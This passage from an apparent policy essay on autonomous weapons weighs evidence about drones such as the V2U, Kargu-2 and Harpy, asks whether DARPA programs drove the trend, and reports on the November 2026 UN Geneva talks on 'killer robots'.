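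The V2U, a Russian drone, is the best evidence for the critics' forecast. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack and then crashes into it. It can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, even when jamming cuts off its radio. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but also in getting the details right, since its troops need to know whether jamming will stop these weapons. The main weakness of this evidence is that it describes what the drone can do but does not identify an attack on a target that no person had selected.

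The dispute over Libya is about what happened before the drones lost contact. The 2021 UN report described Kargu-2 drones being used against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputed this and said that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

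If a drone attacked without a connection to its operator, either of them could have chosen the target. The operator might have selected a truck on a screen and let the drone finish the attack out of contact, or sent the drone toward a retreating column and left it to find a truck. Only the second possibility would support the critics, and the evidence Just Security describes does not establish which occurred.

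### Whether DARPA caused the trend

Even if weapons that choose their own targets become common, DARPA's programs may not be the cause. The V2U came from Russia, the Kargu-2 from Turkey, and Israel's Harpy could hunt radars more than two decades before DARPA began CODE. If these countries developed their weapons independently, DARPA's programs were probably not necessary for any of them. Jamming would better explain the spread, since it gives any army a reason to want such drones.

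The countries may not have worked independently. Russian officials could have read DARPA's announcements and decided to catch up, which would fit Klare's argument about competition. A Russian planning document that cited CODE would support this, but similar features would not, because engineers facing the same jamming are likely to arrive at similar designs.

Russell's original comment does not depend on DARPA having caused anything, because a program can foreshadow a trend without producing it. A Russian drone supports the general forecast, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the accusation about what the United States was planning in 2015.

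Foreign weapons strengthen the critics' argument about competition. If the reports about the V2U are accurate, the United States now has the kind of rival Robert Work worried about in 2016, one more willing to delegate authority to machines. In its memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and orders faster American adoption. Even so, the Pentagon has not publicly withdrawn its promise of human control.

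Recent writers can cite weapons already in use. Just Security discusses the V2U, Kargu-2, Harpy and Altius, but neither it nor Gallego's letter mentions any of DARPA's three programs. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, illustrates American work on cooperating drones with newer efforts such as the Air Force's Loyal Wingman concept. A drone used in war is better evidence about fielded weapons than a research program that ended in 2019, but these few examples do not show that critics have abandoned CODE.

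### The UN talks after November 2026

The Geneva talks ended on November 21, 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, extending the discussions by two years. Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations toward an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

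Most states favored a binding agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Under the consensus rule, either country could block an agreement. Campaigners accused both of preventing stronger language, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably.

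The United States might resist a treaty because it wants autonomous weapons, or because it thinks existing law is enough and expects Russia to cheat. Its resistance therefore does not show whether the Pentagon plans to give up human approval. However, its 2018 objection that negotiations would be premature has become harder to defend, because by the new deadline governments will have had another decade to define autonomous weapons.

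The campaigners in Geneva said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely deployed.
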